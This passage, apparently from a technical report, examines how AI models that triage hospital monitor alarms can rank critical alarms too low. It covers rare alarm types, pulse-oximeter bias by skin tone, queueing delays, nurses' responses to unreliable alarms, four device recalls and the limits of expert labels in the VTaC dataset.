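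Asystole and ventricular fibrillation, which can both kill within minutes, had the fewest true alarms and the lowest AUCs. Common patterns have the most influence on training. Ramachandran gave true alarms of every type the same weight, about twice that of false alarms. The 12 true asystoles carried less than 4% of the total weight and the five true fibrillations less than 2%, compared with 19% for the VT group, so a network could misclassify every true fibrillation with little increase in its average loss.

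With so few cases, though, the ranking of alarm types is unreliable. Each true fibrillation determines a fifth of the AUC for its type. For asystole, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.89, which includes the AUCs of all the other types.

There are also explanations other than rarity. A disconnected sensor produces a flat line that looks like a stopped heart, and Ramachandran attributes the poor result for asystole to this. But Au-Yeung and colleagues correctly classified over 90% of both true and false asystole alarms on other recordings from the same competition. Most of these cases can evidently be told apart from the signals, so the small training set or the network's design probably explains more of the poor result.

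Tachycardia is a clearer example of the network failing where true alarms are not rare. An accuracy of 71% means 18 errors in 62 alarms. Only six of the alarms were false, so the network must have suppressed at least 12 of the 56 true ones. As described, the network receives the signals but not the type of alarm, so it must recognise the rhythm before it can use the fact that 90% of tachycardia alarms in the dataset were true.

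Within a single alarm type, the most dangerous episodes can be rare too. If the share of true VT alarms that were life-threatening was the same in VTaC as at UCSF, about 100 of VTaC's 1,441 true alarms would be life-threatening. VTaC's labels record only whether VT was present, so a model scores the same for catching one of those 100 as for catching a brief, harmless run.

### Biased oxygen readings

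A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much of each the tissue absorbs. Blood absorbs more red light as it loses oxygen. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that skin pigment reduced this change. The oximeter's output therefore changed less, so a dangerous fall in oxygen could look milder than it was.

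Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation falls by one percentage point a minute, the alarm limit is 90% and the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high. The alarm sounds 90 seconds late. If the saturation stops falling at 89%, the oximeter shows 90.5% and no alarm sounds, so the triage model has nothing to rank. The missing alarm doesn't count as a lost true alarm, so the model's measured sensitivity could still be 100%.

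*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this effect, tested five fingertip devices on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units in England. It compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

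That small shift caused many more missed cases because so many readings lie near the limit. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, depending on the device. Each device missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with darker skin. The devices also gave these patients fewer false warnings, so a hospital that judged its oxygen alarms only by how many were false would see better results for the patients at greater risk.

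These were devices for home use, and Martin and colleagues did not test the sensors attached to the patients' bedside monitors. The evidence on hospital equipment is more limited. They cite a study in which one hospital-grade oximeter considerably overestimated oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin, but the study had only 12 participants. Two larger studies, with about 400 patients each, reached different conclusions about whether skin tone affected readings, and both assessed skin tone subjectively.

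Sleep research shows that the bias can also affect event detection. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), investigators at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, first identified breathing events from airflow. Oxygen-based scoring then detected roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white participants. Race is only a rough stand-in for skin tone, but the missed events resemble alarms that fail to sound.

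The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), cites laboratory evidence that some oximeters are less accurate on dark skin, especially at low saturations. It warns that an oximeter's failure to raise an alarm can delay treatment, and recommends testing on 150 or more people with a wide range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues consider the draft's criteria too lenient, because a device could pass with a 1.5-point difference in bias across skin tones, about the largest they observed.

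The draft is non-binding, and FDA marks it as not for implementation. In October 2026, FDA put the final version on its second-tier priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). FDA publishes documents on that list only if resources permit.

The bias matters most for oxygen alarms and for deterioration scores that include saturation. The VT models use the shape of the light sensor's wave instead of the saturation percentage, so an overstated percentage doesn't enter their calculations directly.

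### Records of treated patients

Hospital records show what happened to patients after staff treated them, so a model trained on outcomes can rate a dangerous state as safe. In the 1990s, a model trained on pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. Doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate.

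The same could happen with alarms. Suppose a certain fall in blood pressure leads to cardiac arrest in 30% of patients without prompt treatment and 2% with it. If nurses treat 95% of these patients promptly, the recorded arrest rate is 3.4%. A milder sign that nobody treats might have a recorded rate of 5%, and a model trained on these records would rank it above the fall in pressure. If nurses then responded more slowly to the fall in pressure, its arrest rate would rise towards 30%. Hospitals cannot withhold treatment to measure this effect, so its size in real alarm data is hard to establish.

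VTaC largely avoids the problem because its experts judged whether the signals showed VT, regardless of what happened to the patient. Models that predict deterioration are more exposed to it, as are models trained on staff responses. Klopfenstein and colleagues use those responses to define whether an alarm is actionable. If a nurse missed a critical alarm, this definition would label it not actionable, and the model would learn to repeat the mistake.

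### Differences between hospitals

A model's p depends on how common true alarms were in its training data. About 13% of the VT alarms judged at UCSF were true, compared with 29% in VTaC. Suppose a model trained on alarms like UCSF's gives a new alarm a p of 0.10. If the hospitals differed only in the share of their alarms that were true, an alarm with the same signal would have a 23% chance of being true at a hospital like those in VTaC. With a threshold of 1/6, the model would suppress an alarm there that it should have retained.

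Equipment can cause similar errors. Monitors from different manufacturers filter and scale signals differently, and a model may learn to recognise the brand. If one brand raised mostly false alarms in the training data, its typical signal size could lower p even for a real arrhythmia. Syed and Yasaei warn that models could use measurements of absolute signal size in this way. Rescaling each channel removes this clue but leaves differences in filtering. Syed and Yasaei also had to choose some filter settings and ECG leads themselves because the published VTaC protocol doesn't specify them, so two teams with the same recordings may give their models different inputs.

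A patient whose beats are always wide because of a conduction block may look abnormal to a model trained mostly on people with narrow beats. Ramachandran suggests calibrating the model to each patient, but did not test this.

VTaC includes three US hospitals and monitors from three manufacturers, but it lacks identifiers, so nobody can train a model on two of the hospitals and test it on the third. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues say that its official split separates patients, but Syed and Yasaei could confirm only that no recording appears in both the training and test sets. If some patients do appear in both, test scores would overstate how well a model performs on new patients.

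### What more data would cure

More labelled alarms would probably improve average performance. The physics-informed network's score rose from 68.90 with 10% of the training labels to 73.13 with 20%, 78.75 with 50% and 85.08 with all of them, and had not begun to level off. Detection of rare emergencies would improve too, but only with very large collections. At the rate in Ramachandran's dataset, a hospital group would need about 10,000 alarms to collect 100 true ventricular fibrillation alarms. Data from more hospitals would reduce errors caused by unfamiliar monitors and patients, if researchers knew which hospital each alarm came from.

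Recordings of real faults in channels still marked as working would help with failed sensors. More examples from patients without a pulse sensor could make p more accurate for them, but could not replace the missing pulse signal. Separating arrhythmias from artefacts that look identical on every available channel requires another signal. Biased oxygen readings require better sensors, or arterial blood samples to correct them. A larger set of treated patients would only reinforce a model's prediction that a dangerous state is safe, unless the records also showed who was treated and the training method accounted for it.

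## What happens to an alarm that is ranked too low

A low-ranked alarm, unlike a suppressed one, still appears on a screen or phone, where a nurse may find it in time. How soon that happens depends on how many other alarms are waiting and on how staff treat alarms marked low. Faults between the monitor and the nurse can also hide an alarm that the software detected correctly, as happened in four cases that regulators or manufacturers documented.

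### From a rank to a delay

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay for a simple case. One nurse answers all the alarms, which have two priorities. The nurse finishes with one alarm before starting another and always takes waiting high-priority alarms first. The average waits are:

W(high) = W0 / (1 − a)

W(low) = W0 / ((1 − a)(1 − b))

The load a is the fraction of the nurse's time that high-priority alarms take up, and b is the fraction that all alarms together take up. W0 is the average time a new alarm waits for the nurse to finish the current alarm, counting zero when the nurse is free.

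The formulas come from adding up the work ahead of a new alarm. A high-priority alarm waits W0 plus the time the nurse needs for the high-priority alarms already in line, which averages a × W(high). So W(high) = W0 + a × W(high), which rearranges to the first formula. A low-priority alarm waits for all of that work, for the low-priority alarms ahead of it, and for any high-priority alarms that arrive later and overtake it. The last two add b × W(low), so W(low) = W(high) / (1 − b).

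Suppose 3 high-priority and 24 low-priority alarms arrive each hour and each takes a nurse two minutes on average. The high-priority alarms fill 6 minutes of the hour, so a = 0.1, and all 27 fill 54 minutes, so b = 0.9. Suppose handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most visits are short and a few are long. The average time left on a visit is then two minutes, however long the nurse has already been there. The nurse is busy 90% of the time, so W0, the average wait for any current visit to end, is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 minutes. On average, an alarm ranked high waits 1.8 / 0.9 = 2 minutes, and an alarm ranked low waits 1.8 / (0.9 × 0.1) = 20 minutes.

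A critical alarm that the model ranks low waits 18 minutes longer on average. If the patient's heart has stopped, a delay that long reduces the chance of survival to almost none.

Without any ranking, every alarm in this example would wait 18 minutes. Misranking a critical alarm therefore adds only 2 minutes to its wait, while ranking it correctly cuts the wait by 16. A model that ranked three random alarms an hour high would leave the average wait of critical alarms at 18 minutes, so any model better than chance would shorten it. This is a good reason to rank alarms, but the average can hide errors. If the model misranks one critical alarm in 20, critical alarms wait 2.9 minutes on average, and a hospital that looked only at this figure might not notice that some wait 20 minutes.

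The delay also rises steeply with workload. In this table, high-priority alarms stay at three an hour and only the number of low-priority alarms changes.

| Low-priority alarms an hour | Average wait if ranked high | Average wait if ranked low |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.1 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 18 | 1.6 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 24 | 2.0 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 26 | 2.1 minutes | 64 minutes |

Two extra alarms an hour more than triple the wait for a misranked alarm but add only seconds for a correctly ranked one. A hospital that tracks response times only for high-priority alarms would barely see the change. Halving the number of low-priority alarms cuts the wait for a misranked alarm from 20 minutes to about two, so safely removing false alarms also protects the critical alarms that the model ranks too low.

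Ranking more alarms high is a less effective remedy. If the model moved 9 of the 24 low-priority alarms into the high class, the wait for high-priority alarms would rise from 2 minutes to 3, and the wait for the remaining low-priority alarms would rise from 20 minutes to 30. The model would misrank fewer critical alarms, but any it still misranked would wait longer.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. Alarms arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady rate. Both priorities take equally long to handle. The nurse has no other work, answers every alarm eventually, and takes alarms of the same priority in order of arrival. No alarm stops by itself, and nobody corrects a wrong rank. The load of 27 alarms an hour is heavy but plausible, since three and a half beds at UCSF produced about that many in 2013.

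Relaxing the assumptions can lengthen or shorten the waits. Real alarms often come in bursts, which lengthen them. If the nurse drops a low-priority task as soon as a high-priority alarm sounds, as the IEC definition of high priority requires, the high-priority wait falls to about 13 seconds, but a low-priority alarm still waits 20 minutes for a first visit. If a second nurse shares the same 27 alarms, the low-priority wait falls to about half a minute. The 20-minute figure therefore applies to one overstretched nurse and does not predict the wait on a typical ward.

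### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The formula assumes that the nurse answers every alarm in the end, but people often ignore alarms that have usually been wrong. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding computer task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

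The alarms also came in three urgency levels, each with its own colour and sound. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a doctoral thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that urgency level had a modest but statistically significant effect on how often students responded. A wrong label can therefore make a response less likely as well as delay it.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that averaging can create the illusion of probability matching. Students in a simulated chemical plant watched containers pass a quality check, which marked each one as faulty with a red light or good with a green light. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed how many containers were faulty so that the share of correct red lights ranged from 10%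 to 90%.

In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way to check a light before responding. When 10% of the red lights were correct, they eventually responded to about 16% of them. When 70% or more were correct, they responded to almost all. But participants differed widely. Of the 35 for whom at most half of the red lights were correct, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. If nurses differ as much, the chance that anyone answers a low-ranked alarm depends heavily on who is on duty.

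People neglected far fewer alarms when they could check them. In the second experiment, participants could inspect a container in about eight seconds, and they checked most red lights even when 90% were false. Raising the time to about 14 seconds made little difference. Adding a third simultaneous task had a much larger effect, and participants whose red lights were correct only 10% of the time again ignored most of them. On a ward, a link from the alarm to the patient's waveforms could help in a similar way, but the result suggests staff would use it least when they are busiest.

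### Whether anyone re-checks a "safe" result

The green light in these experiments is the closest laboratory equivalent to a model deciding that an alarm can wait, and the share of green lights that were wrong corresponds to unsafe-suppression risk. Participants checked practically none of the green lights when 2% were wrong, and about 40% when 7% were wrong. With the third task added, that 40% fell to about 9%.

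These error rates are close to the risks in Syed and Yasaei's tests, which were 2.9% with all channels present and 7.5% without a working pulse sensor. If nurses behaved like the students, they would seldom re-check suppressed alarms from patients with all channels present, and a heavy workload would stop most re-checking for patients without a working pulse sensor. To treat the two groups differently, nurses would also need to know which group a patient was in.

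Nurses might check less often than the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, who practised with feedback and were then told exactly how often the system was wrong. Nurses rarely have that information, and a suppressed alarm leaves them no green light to click on. But nurses might also check more often, because they have patients to protect. The students took more trouble to avoid missing a fault than to avoid a false alarm, even though they lost the same number of points for either error.

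A better triage model may make the problem worse. If the model misranks one critical alarm in a 12-hour shift with 24 low-priority alarms an hour, that alarm is one of 288, or 0.35%. In an experiment where 10% of red lights were correct, participants who could not check a light responded to only about a sixth of them. The fewer errors the model makes, the more staff learn to treat low-ranked alarms as unimportant, so they may be least likely to look when an error does occur.

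### Evidence from nurses

Nurses at a Philadelphia children's hospital responded much faster to critical alarms than to alarms overall. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports on video recordings of 38 nurses caring for 100 patients. Researchers judged 50 of the 11,745 alarms critical, and nurses responded to those in about a minute on average. The average response to all alarms took more than ten minutes, according to *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary by AHRQ, a US government health research agency.

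The nurses could clearly tell somehow which alarms were urgent, probably partly from what they knew about the patient. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses used clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond, and judged an intervention necessary in only 7% of the responses observed. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), experienced intensive care nurses described combining an alarm's tone and colour with the patient's condition, without checking each device. A wrong label would make the tone and colour misleading, but nurses would still have their knowledge of the patient.

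That knowledge could also mislead them. Nurses interviewed in 2026 for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* said that they prioritise alarms from emergency patients when short-staffed. A patient whom everyone considers stable would then have little protection from a wrong low rank, because both the rank and the nurses' own view of the patient would suggest that the alarm could wait.

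Nurses say that they follow the label. In *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors*, a 2026 survey of critical care nurses in Malawi, the statement that they prioritise by alarm level when several alarms sound at once scored 4.38 out of 5. The statement that they respond immediately to an alarm scored 4.46, but the Philadelphia recordings suggest that such answers may describe what nurses intend to do better than what they actually do.

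In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026) timed responses to 49 alarms over 84 hours at a well-resourced hospital in São Paulo. The mean response time was 2.5 minutes, but three alarms went unanswered for more than five minutes, which the team counted as ignored. A ventilator pressure alarm went unanswered for 14 minutes before a nurse called a physiotherapist. A blood pressure alarm was unanswered for almost as long before a technician took a new reading, and a heart rate alarm for just over five minutes before a nurse adjusted a drug infusion. At least two of the three alarms led to more than a check. The team did not record the alarms' priorities, so the study cannot show whether a low rank contributed to these delays.

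In the same hospital, 28 of 33 nurses said that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response, but only one of the 92 staff surveyed had difficulty understanding an alarm's priority. In *Critical Care Nurses' Practices in Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), nurses in the West Bank ranked that difficulty third among nine barriers. Staff who find priorities easy to read may follow them faster, including when the priorities are wrong.

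None of these studies deliberately gave nurses a wrong priority, so any account of what would happen to a misranked alarm on a real ward is an inference. Simulations of dangerously low oxygen in children's wards show what can get an alarm answered after the first nurse misses it. AHRQ lists four safeguards: a second notification, teamwork, a monitor that staff can see from outside the room, and someone already at the bedside. If a triage model sends its low rank to every screen and phone, the second notification repeats the error. The other three depend on somebody noticing the patient or the monitor without prompting.

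When the software ranks an alarm too low, the nurse must decide whether to overrule the ranking. Wells and Park (2026) report in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors.

### Two years without review

The following four cases were failures of configuration, routing or design. None has been shown to be an error by a classifier, the part of a triage model that judges whether an alarm is true. They matter for AI triage because a model's output passes through the same settings, connections and device defaults. Patients could die from such failures even if a model ranked every alarm correctly, and a test on recorded alarms would not reveal these failures.

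The largest case involved heart monitors that patients wear at home. The monitors send ECG events to the Monitoring Service Application, software made by Philips subsidiary Braemar. Cardiology technicians review the events and notify the patient's clinician of serious ones. According to FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the software failed to route some events received between July 2022 and July 2024 to a technician. An algorithm had already identified arrhythmias in these events, including ventricular tachycardia, pauses in the heartbeat and serious conduction blocks. Some met the criteria for notifying a clinician, but no notification went out. FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and 2 reported deaths related to the fault.

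The cause was a disabled step called secondary analysis. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) classes the cause as "use error", but the company's letter describes a software configuration issue. The recall covers versions 6.5 to 7.4 and lists 41,282 customers. Only one copy of the software is in use, so one wrong setting could affect patients across the United States.

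The fault affected events for two years, and customers received a letter on December 18, 2024, five months after that period ended. Philips offered to reprocess old recordings if the prescribing clinician asked. Any emergencies this found would appear in a summary report on a website, without the usual urgent notification.

A daily count could have exposed the fault within a day or so. Every event the system receives should end in either a technician's review or a recorded decision to close it, so reviews and closures should add up to the number of events received. Staff would need to compare these totals separately for each type of arrhythmia, because the fault affected only some events and the overall number of reviews could have looked normal.

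If a triage model sits between detection and review, alarms may not reach staff when the model fails or is switched off. A safer design would send every alarm straight to staff whenever the model is unavailable. Staff would again receive many unimportant alarms, but they would notice the increase and report it.

### Missing alarms on the remote screen

Vital Sync, from Covidien, a Medtronic company, forwards data and alarms from bedside monitors to remote screens. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall HealthCast "Vital Sync" Remote Patient Monitoring System* (2026) records that a customer reported a missing "SpO2 No Pulse" alarm, which sounds when the oxygen sensor detects no pulse. Vital Sync's software had not been set up to receive that alarm from the RespArray bedside monitor. Covidien then found the same fault in two alarms that sound when no breathing is detected, one based on exhaled carbon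 dioxide and the other on a separate breathing signal.

Missing pulse and missing breath are among the most urgent conditions a monitor can report. A nurse relying on the remote screen would have seen the patient's other alarms as usual and had no reason to suspect that these three could not appear there. The system was meant only to supplement the bedside monitor, so a nurse within earshot of that monitor could still respond.

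FDA gives no starting date for the fault, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed. The recall covers versions from 3.3.1 to 4.0.2, so the fault persisted through several releases. It affected 78 systems in the United States and Spain. On January 30, 2026, Covidien told customers in writing to warn staff and keep the notice posted until a software update was installed.

Before installation, an engineer could have compared the alarms that RespArray can raise with those that Vital Sync accepts, then confirmed the result by triggering each alarm once at the bedside and looking for it on the remote screen. Testing only a few common alarms could easily have missed the fault because the connection itself worked.

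Alarms lost on the link to a triage model would never reach it, so they would not appear among the alarms it suppressed. Experts reviewing a sample of the suppressed alarms would therefore miss the loss, and only a comparison with the bedside monitor's own log would show it.

### When the quota runs out

The Zio AT, made by iRhythm, is a patch that records a patient's ECG continuously and transmits selected events for review. According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023), it could send at most 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected events before transmission stopped. iRhythm did not disclose the limit to physicians in the instructions. A small alert appeared on reports when a device was near the limit, with no explanation of what it meant, and patients received no warning.

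FDA inspectors found 28 complaints since June 2019 about physicians not receiving required notifications of serious episodes while the patient was wearing the device (FDA, 2022). The warning letter refers to two deaths among these complaints. In one complaint, a patient died after ventricular tachycardia (VT) and ventricular fibrillation. The physician had asked to be notified of such events immediately but heard about them eight days later. Another patient had 32 minutes of sustained VT with loss of consciousness, which the service reported a week late. These documents show that notifications failed, but not that earlier ones would have saved the patients.

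iRhythm had known about the problem since at least 2019, about three years before the inspection. It argued that the limit was a design limitation and not a defect. FDA replied that devices were reaching the limit more often than the design intended, which did make it a defect. In September 2022 the company began a recall that updated the instructions, and FDA (2024) later cleared the device. The limits of 100 and 500 remain, but iRhythm's *Zio AT® Safety Information* now discloses them.

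The quota in effect ranked events by order of arrival. Once 500 automatically detected events had been sent, however trivial, a later one was not sent even if it was fatal. False detections could have used up the quota in the same way as real ones. FDA also found that iRhythm had reused circuit boards without fully erasing the previous patient's data, which could have taken up part of the new patient's quota.

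A triage model that sends staff only its ten highest-ranked alarms per hour would have a similar weakness. In an hour with 11 emergencies, staff would not be alerted to one of them even if the model ranked every alarm correctly. Any such cap needs an exception for the most dangerous alarms.

iRhythm could have found the failures by comparing two records it already had. The patch kept the full ECG, and the company produced a final report from it after the patient returned the device. Any event in that report that met the physician's criteria for immediate notification should have had a matching notification from the days of wear. Counting transmissions as they accumulated would have given an earlier warning, before the device went silent.

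The inspection also found a separate delay with an administrative cause. When a patient's registration was incomplete, iRhythm's system withheld the ECG data, so nobody could read it. Some reports were waiting for billing or insurance details. The company had known about this since 2017, and inspectors confirmed 39 examples. Checking the age of the oldest unread event would have revealed these delays.

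### A low-priority alarm that ends a high-priority one

The Nellcor bedside monitor measures oxygen saturation and pulse rate. In June 2025, Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) informed hospitals that users had failed to hear or recognise its alarms, which delayed treatment and in some cases preceded a death. Monitors returned by customers passed their tests and met their specifications. A copy of the US recall record, *FDA recall Z-2151-2025* (2025), lists the recall as Class II, one level less serious than the Philips recall.

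One problem Medtronic described was the priority of the "sensor off" alarm. This alarm sounds once every 16 seconds, with a steady yellow light, when the sensor comes off or detects no blood flow. Medtronic's letter to Australian customers, *Critical* (2025), explains that if either happens just after a higher-priority alarm, the monitor ends that alarm. A nurse may then assume that the patient has recovered, even though the monitor can no longer measure the patient's condition. The manual did not explain how to raise the priority of the "sensor off" alarm.

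Suppose a patient's oxygen level falls and the monitor sounds an urgent alarm. The patient grows restless and pulls off the sensor. An occasional beep replaces the urgent alarm, while the oxygen level continues to fall. The alarm could change in the same way if the patient's heart stopped, because blood would stop flowing through the finger.

Medtronic did not establish that this sequence caused any of the reported deaths. In its notices, the company also warned about alarms that were too quiet and monitors set to the wrong mode, but it did not say when the sensor-off problem was first discovered. Because the priority was a default and the notices cover all serial numbers, the risk probably existed for as long as hospitals had used the monitor with that setting.

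Testing each alarm separately would not have revealed the danger, since each one worked as specified. A tester would have had to simulate low oxygen, remove the sensor while the urgent alarm was sounding, and observe the monitor's response. A triage model that scores alarms one at a time could make the same mistake. Most sensor-off alarms are harmless, so a low rank would usually be right. But a sensor-off alarm that follows a fall in oxygen should keep the earlier alarm's urgency until someone has checked the patient.

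## Finding out which suppressed alarms were critical

An expert has to review the recording to judge whether a suppressed alarm was real. Researchers do this for whole collections of alarms, such as VTaC, to test models before hospitals use them. A hospital can do it for an audit sample, a random selection of the alarms its own model suppressed. Either way, the count of missed critical alarms depends on how well the experts judge and which alarms they review.

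Both methods leave out emergencies that never triggered an alarm. VTaC contains only VT alarms from bedside monitors. If those monitors had missed half of all VT, a model that retained every true alarm in VTaC would still have a sensitivity of 100%. Such misses may be rare, since AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website, puts monitors' sensitivity for arrhythmias at close to 100%.

Studies that used two devices on the same patients are less reassuring. In *Continuous ECG monitoring versus mobile telemetry*, a mobile telemetry service reported VT in 7 patients, while a continuous recorder documented it in 13. In *Comparison of Postoperative Continuous Wireless Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring with Traditional Telemetry*, 53 heart surgery patients wore two monitors for 48 hours, and the monitors disagreed on 26 of 169 true events. Neither study measured how often intensive care monitors miss VT. The UCSF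 School of Nursing describes a project that may help by comparing the bedside monitor with an earlier UCSF algorithm and a new AI model. This comparison can reveal VT that one detector misses and another finds, but not VT that all three miss.

### How experts labelled VTaC

Lehman and colleagues started with 20,158 continuous recordings from 2013 to 2022, which lasted 4.5 days on average. They randomly chose 2,376 recordings that contained VT alarms and took at most five alarms from each, 5,742 in total. For each alarm they extracted ten minutes of signal, half of it from after the alarm. The experts may therefore have had evidence that is unavailable to a model working in real time.

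The six annotators were an arrhythmia technician with more than 40 years' experience, a physician who had built an earlier standard arrhythmia database, three other clinicians and an engineer. At least two of them independently marked each alarm as true, false, uncertain or unreadable. If they disagreed, they discussed the alarm or a third person cast the deciding vote.

| Final label | Annotators agreed | Disagreed, then settled | Total |
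|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,222 | 219 | 1,441 |
| False | 3,173 | 423 | 3,596 |
| Uncertain | 19 | 83 | 102 |
| Unreadable | 120 | 91 | 211 |
| All | 4,534 | 816 | 5,350 |

The annotators disagreed on 1,208 alarms (21%) and never settled 392 of them. The team excluded those 392, along with the 313 marked uncertain or unreadable, and kept 5,037.

Two experts can also agree on a wrong label. Suppose that one of the two annotators is wrong whenever they disagree, and that they make mistakes independently. To disagree on 21% of alarms, each would have to be wrong about 12% of the time, and both would be wrong on 1.4% of alarms, or about 80. At that rate, the test set of 482 alarms would contain roughly seven wrong labels, more than the four to six true alarms that the best networks missed. Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same noisy trace can mislead both annotators. Lehman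 and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by two annotators would remain in the labels.

### Leaving out the hard cases

The excluded alarms make up 12% of those the experts reviewed, and they probably include many true ones. Of the disputed alarms that ended up with a true or false label, 34% were true, compared with 28% of the undisputed ones. If the 392 unsettled alarms resembled the disputed ones that were settled, about 105 were true.

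About ten of those 105 excluded alarms would have been in the test set. The physics-informed network missed about 6 of the 137 true alarms in the test set, for a sensitivity of 95.6%. If it also missed half of the ten excluded alarms, it would have missed 11 of 147, and its sensitivity would be 92.5%, which would be closer to what a hospital could expect.

A larger labelling project at UCSF shows which patients such exclusions can affect. *An annotated ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarm database* (Pelter, Carey and colleagues, 2023) describes how five nurse scientists labelled 22,325 possible VT events that a new detector had found in 858 intensive care patients. Three annotators reviewed each event, and a fourth reviewed it if only two of them agreed. The first three agreed on 58% of events, and 17% remained unresolved. Almost all the unresolved events came from 17 patients and were hard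 to judge because of a pacemaker rhythm, a conduction block or both. Patients with these abnormalities often have structural heart disease, which puts them at higher risk of real VT. Dropping the unresolved events would therefore remove many alarms from patients who especially need reliable ones.

Pelter and colleagues kept the unresolved events as a separate category. Anyone testing a model on such data can calculate its sensitivity twice, once counting the unresolved events as false and once counting them as true. A large gap between the two results would show that the model's apparent safety depends on cases experts cannot decide.

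Lehman and colleagues released version 1.1 of VTaC in 2026. It adds each annotator's own label, so researchers can check whether a model's mistakes fall mainly on disputed alarms. It also adds unlabelled recordings for networks that learn partly without labels. The folder for training these networks now holds 17,131 recordings, none from the test set. The labelled collection has the same 5,037 alarms as before, so test results still leave out the hardest cases.

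### Does a true alarm matter?

Expert labels seem to carry medical information that raw alarms lack. *Ventricular tachycardia and in-hospital mortality in the intensive care unit* (Prasad, Isaksen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 5,679 intensive care admissions at UCSF. After adjustment for age, sex and existing illness, patients with a ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarm from the bedside monitor died at about the same rate as other patients, while those with expert-confirmed VT died at a 39% higher rate. But the figure was already 38% for VT found by UCSF's new detector before expert review, so most of the improvement over the bedside alarms came from the detector.

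A true alarm may still need no response. *Actionable Ventricular Tachycardia During In-Hospital ECG Monitoring* examined 151 true VT events in 50 patients and counted an event as actionable if staff changed a drug, used a defibrillator or ordered a laboratory test within 15 minutes. At least 97 events led to none of these. The actionable events lasted 56 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for the rest. A model that suppressed only those 97 events would have had a true-alarm loss of 64% and might have harmed nobody.

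Actionability labels are meant to separate these cases, and they are easy to produce from hospital records. Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote rules that check whether treatment followed an alarm. For a low-oxygen alarm, a script compares the patient's breathing support when the alarm started with the highest level in the next 30 minutes. If staff raised the oxygen flow, for example, the script labels the alarm actionable. For every alarm type covered, it also checks for relevant drug changes within 15 minutes.

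The scripts label more than 1,000 alarms a minute, while an annotator at UCSF took about a minute to label one. The Berlin rules cover about half of the 13.5 million alarms in the Berlin hospital's data. The scripts could label that half in under 120 hours, while one expert would need about 114,000 hours.

The faster method is less accurate, partly because staff record treatments for other purposes. Nearly 60% of drug times in the Berlin records had been rounded down to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounds at 10:03 and a nurse gives a drug at 10:04, the record may show 10:00. The drug then appears to come before the alarm, so a simple rule would label the alarm not actionable. The rules also ignore repositioning a patient, which staff often record late or not at all, and blood transfusions, which seldom follow directly after the first alarm.

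Treatment can also make a harmless alarm look important. A patient's arm movement might set off a false heart rate alarm ten minutes before a doctor changes a drug for another reason. The rules exclude treatments planned in advance, but they don't identify the reason for an unplanned change. They also classify each alarm separately, so one drug change can make every related alarm in the preceding 15 minutes actionable. Klopfenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can only presume a link between an alarm and a treatment, and they have not checked the labels at the bedside.

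The method has a more basic flaw when used to audit suppressed alarms, because a suppressed alarm cannot prompt treatment. If a model suppresses 20 alarms for dangerously low oxygen, and nurses happen to notice and treat five of the patients within half an hour, the rules label those five alarms actionable and the other 15 not. The audit would then report only five of the 20 dangerous errors, and the model would look safer the less often nurses happened to notice the patients. The IEC definition avoids this problem because it depends on what experts think staff should have done, not on what they did.

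### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a hospital's monitors raise 10,000 VT alarms. The triage model retains 3,000, of which 1,200 prove true, and suppresses 7,000. Experts cannot review all 7,000, so they review a random sample of 300 and find that 2 were true.

Each reviewed alarm stands for 7,000 / 300, or about 23.3, suppressed alarms. The estimated number of missed true alarms is therefore 2 × 23.3, or about 47. Sensitivity is 1,200 / (1,200 + 47), or about 96%.

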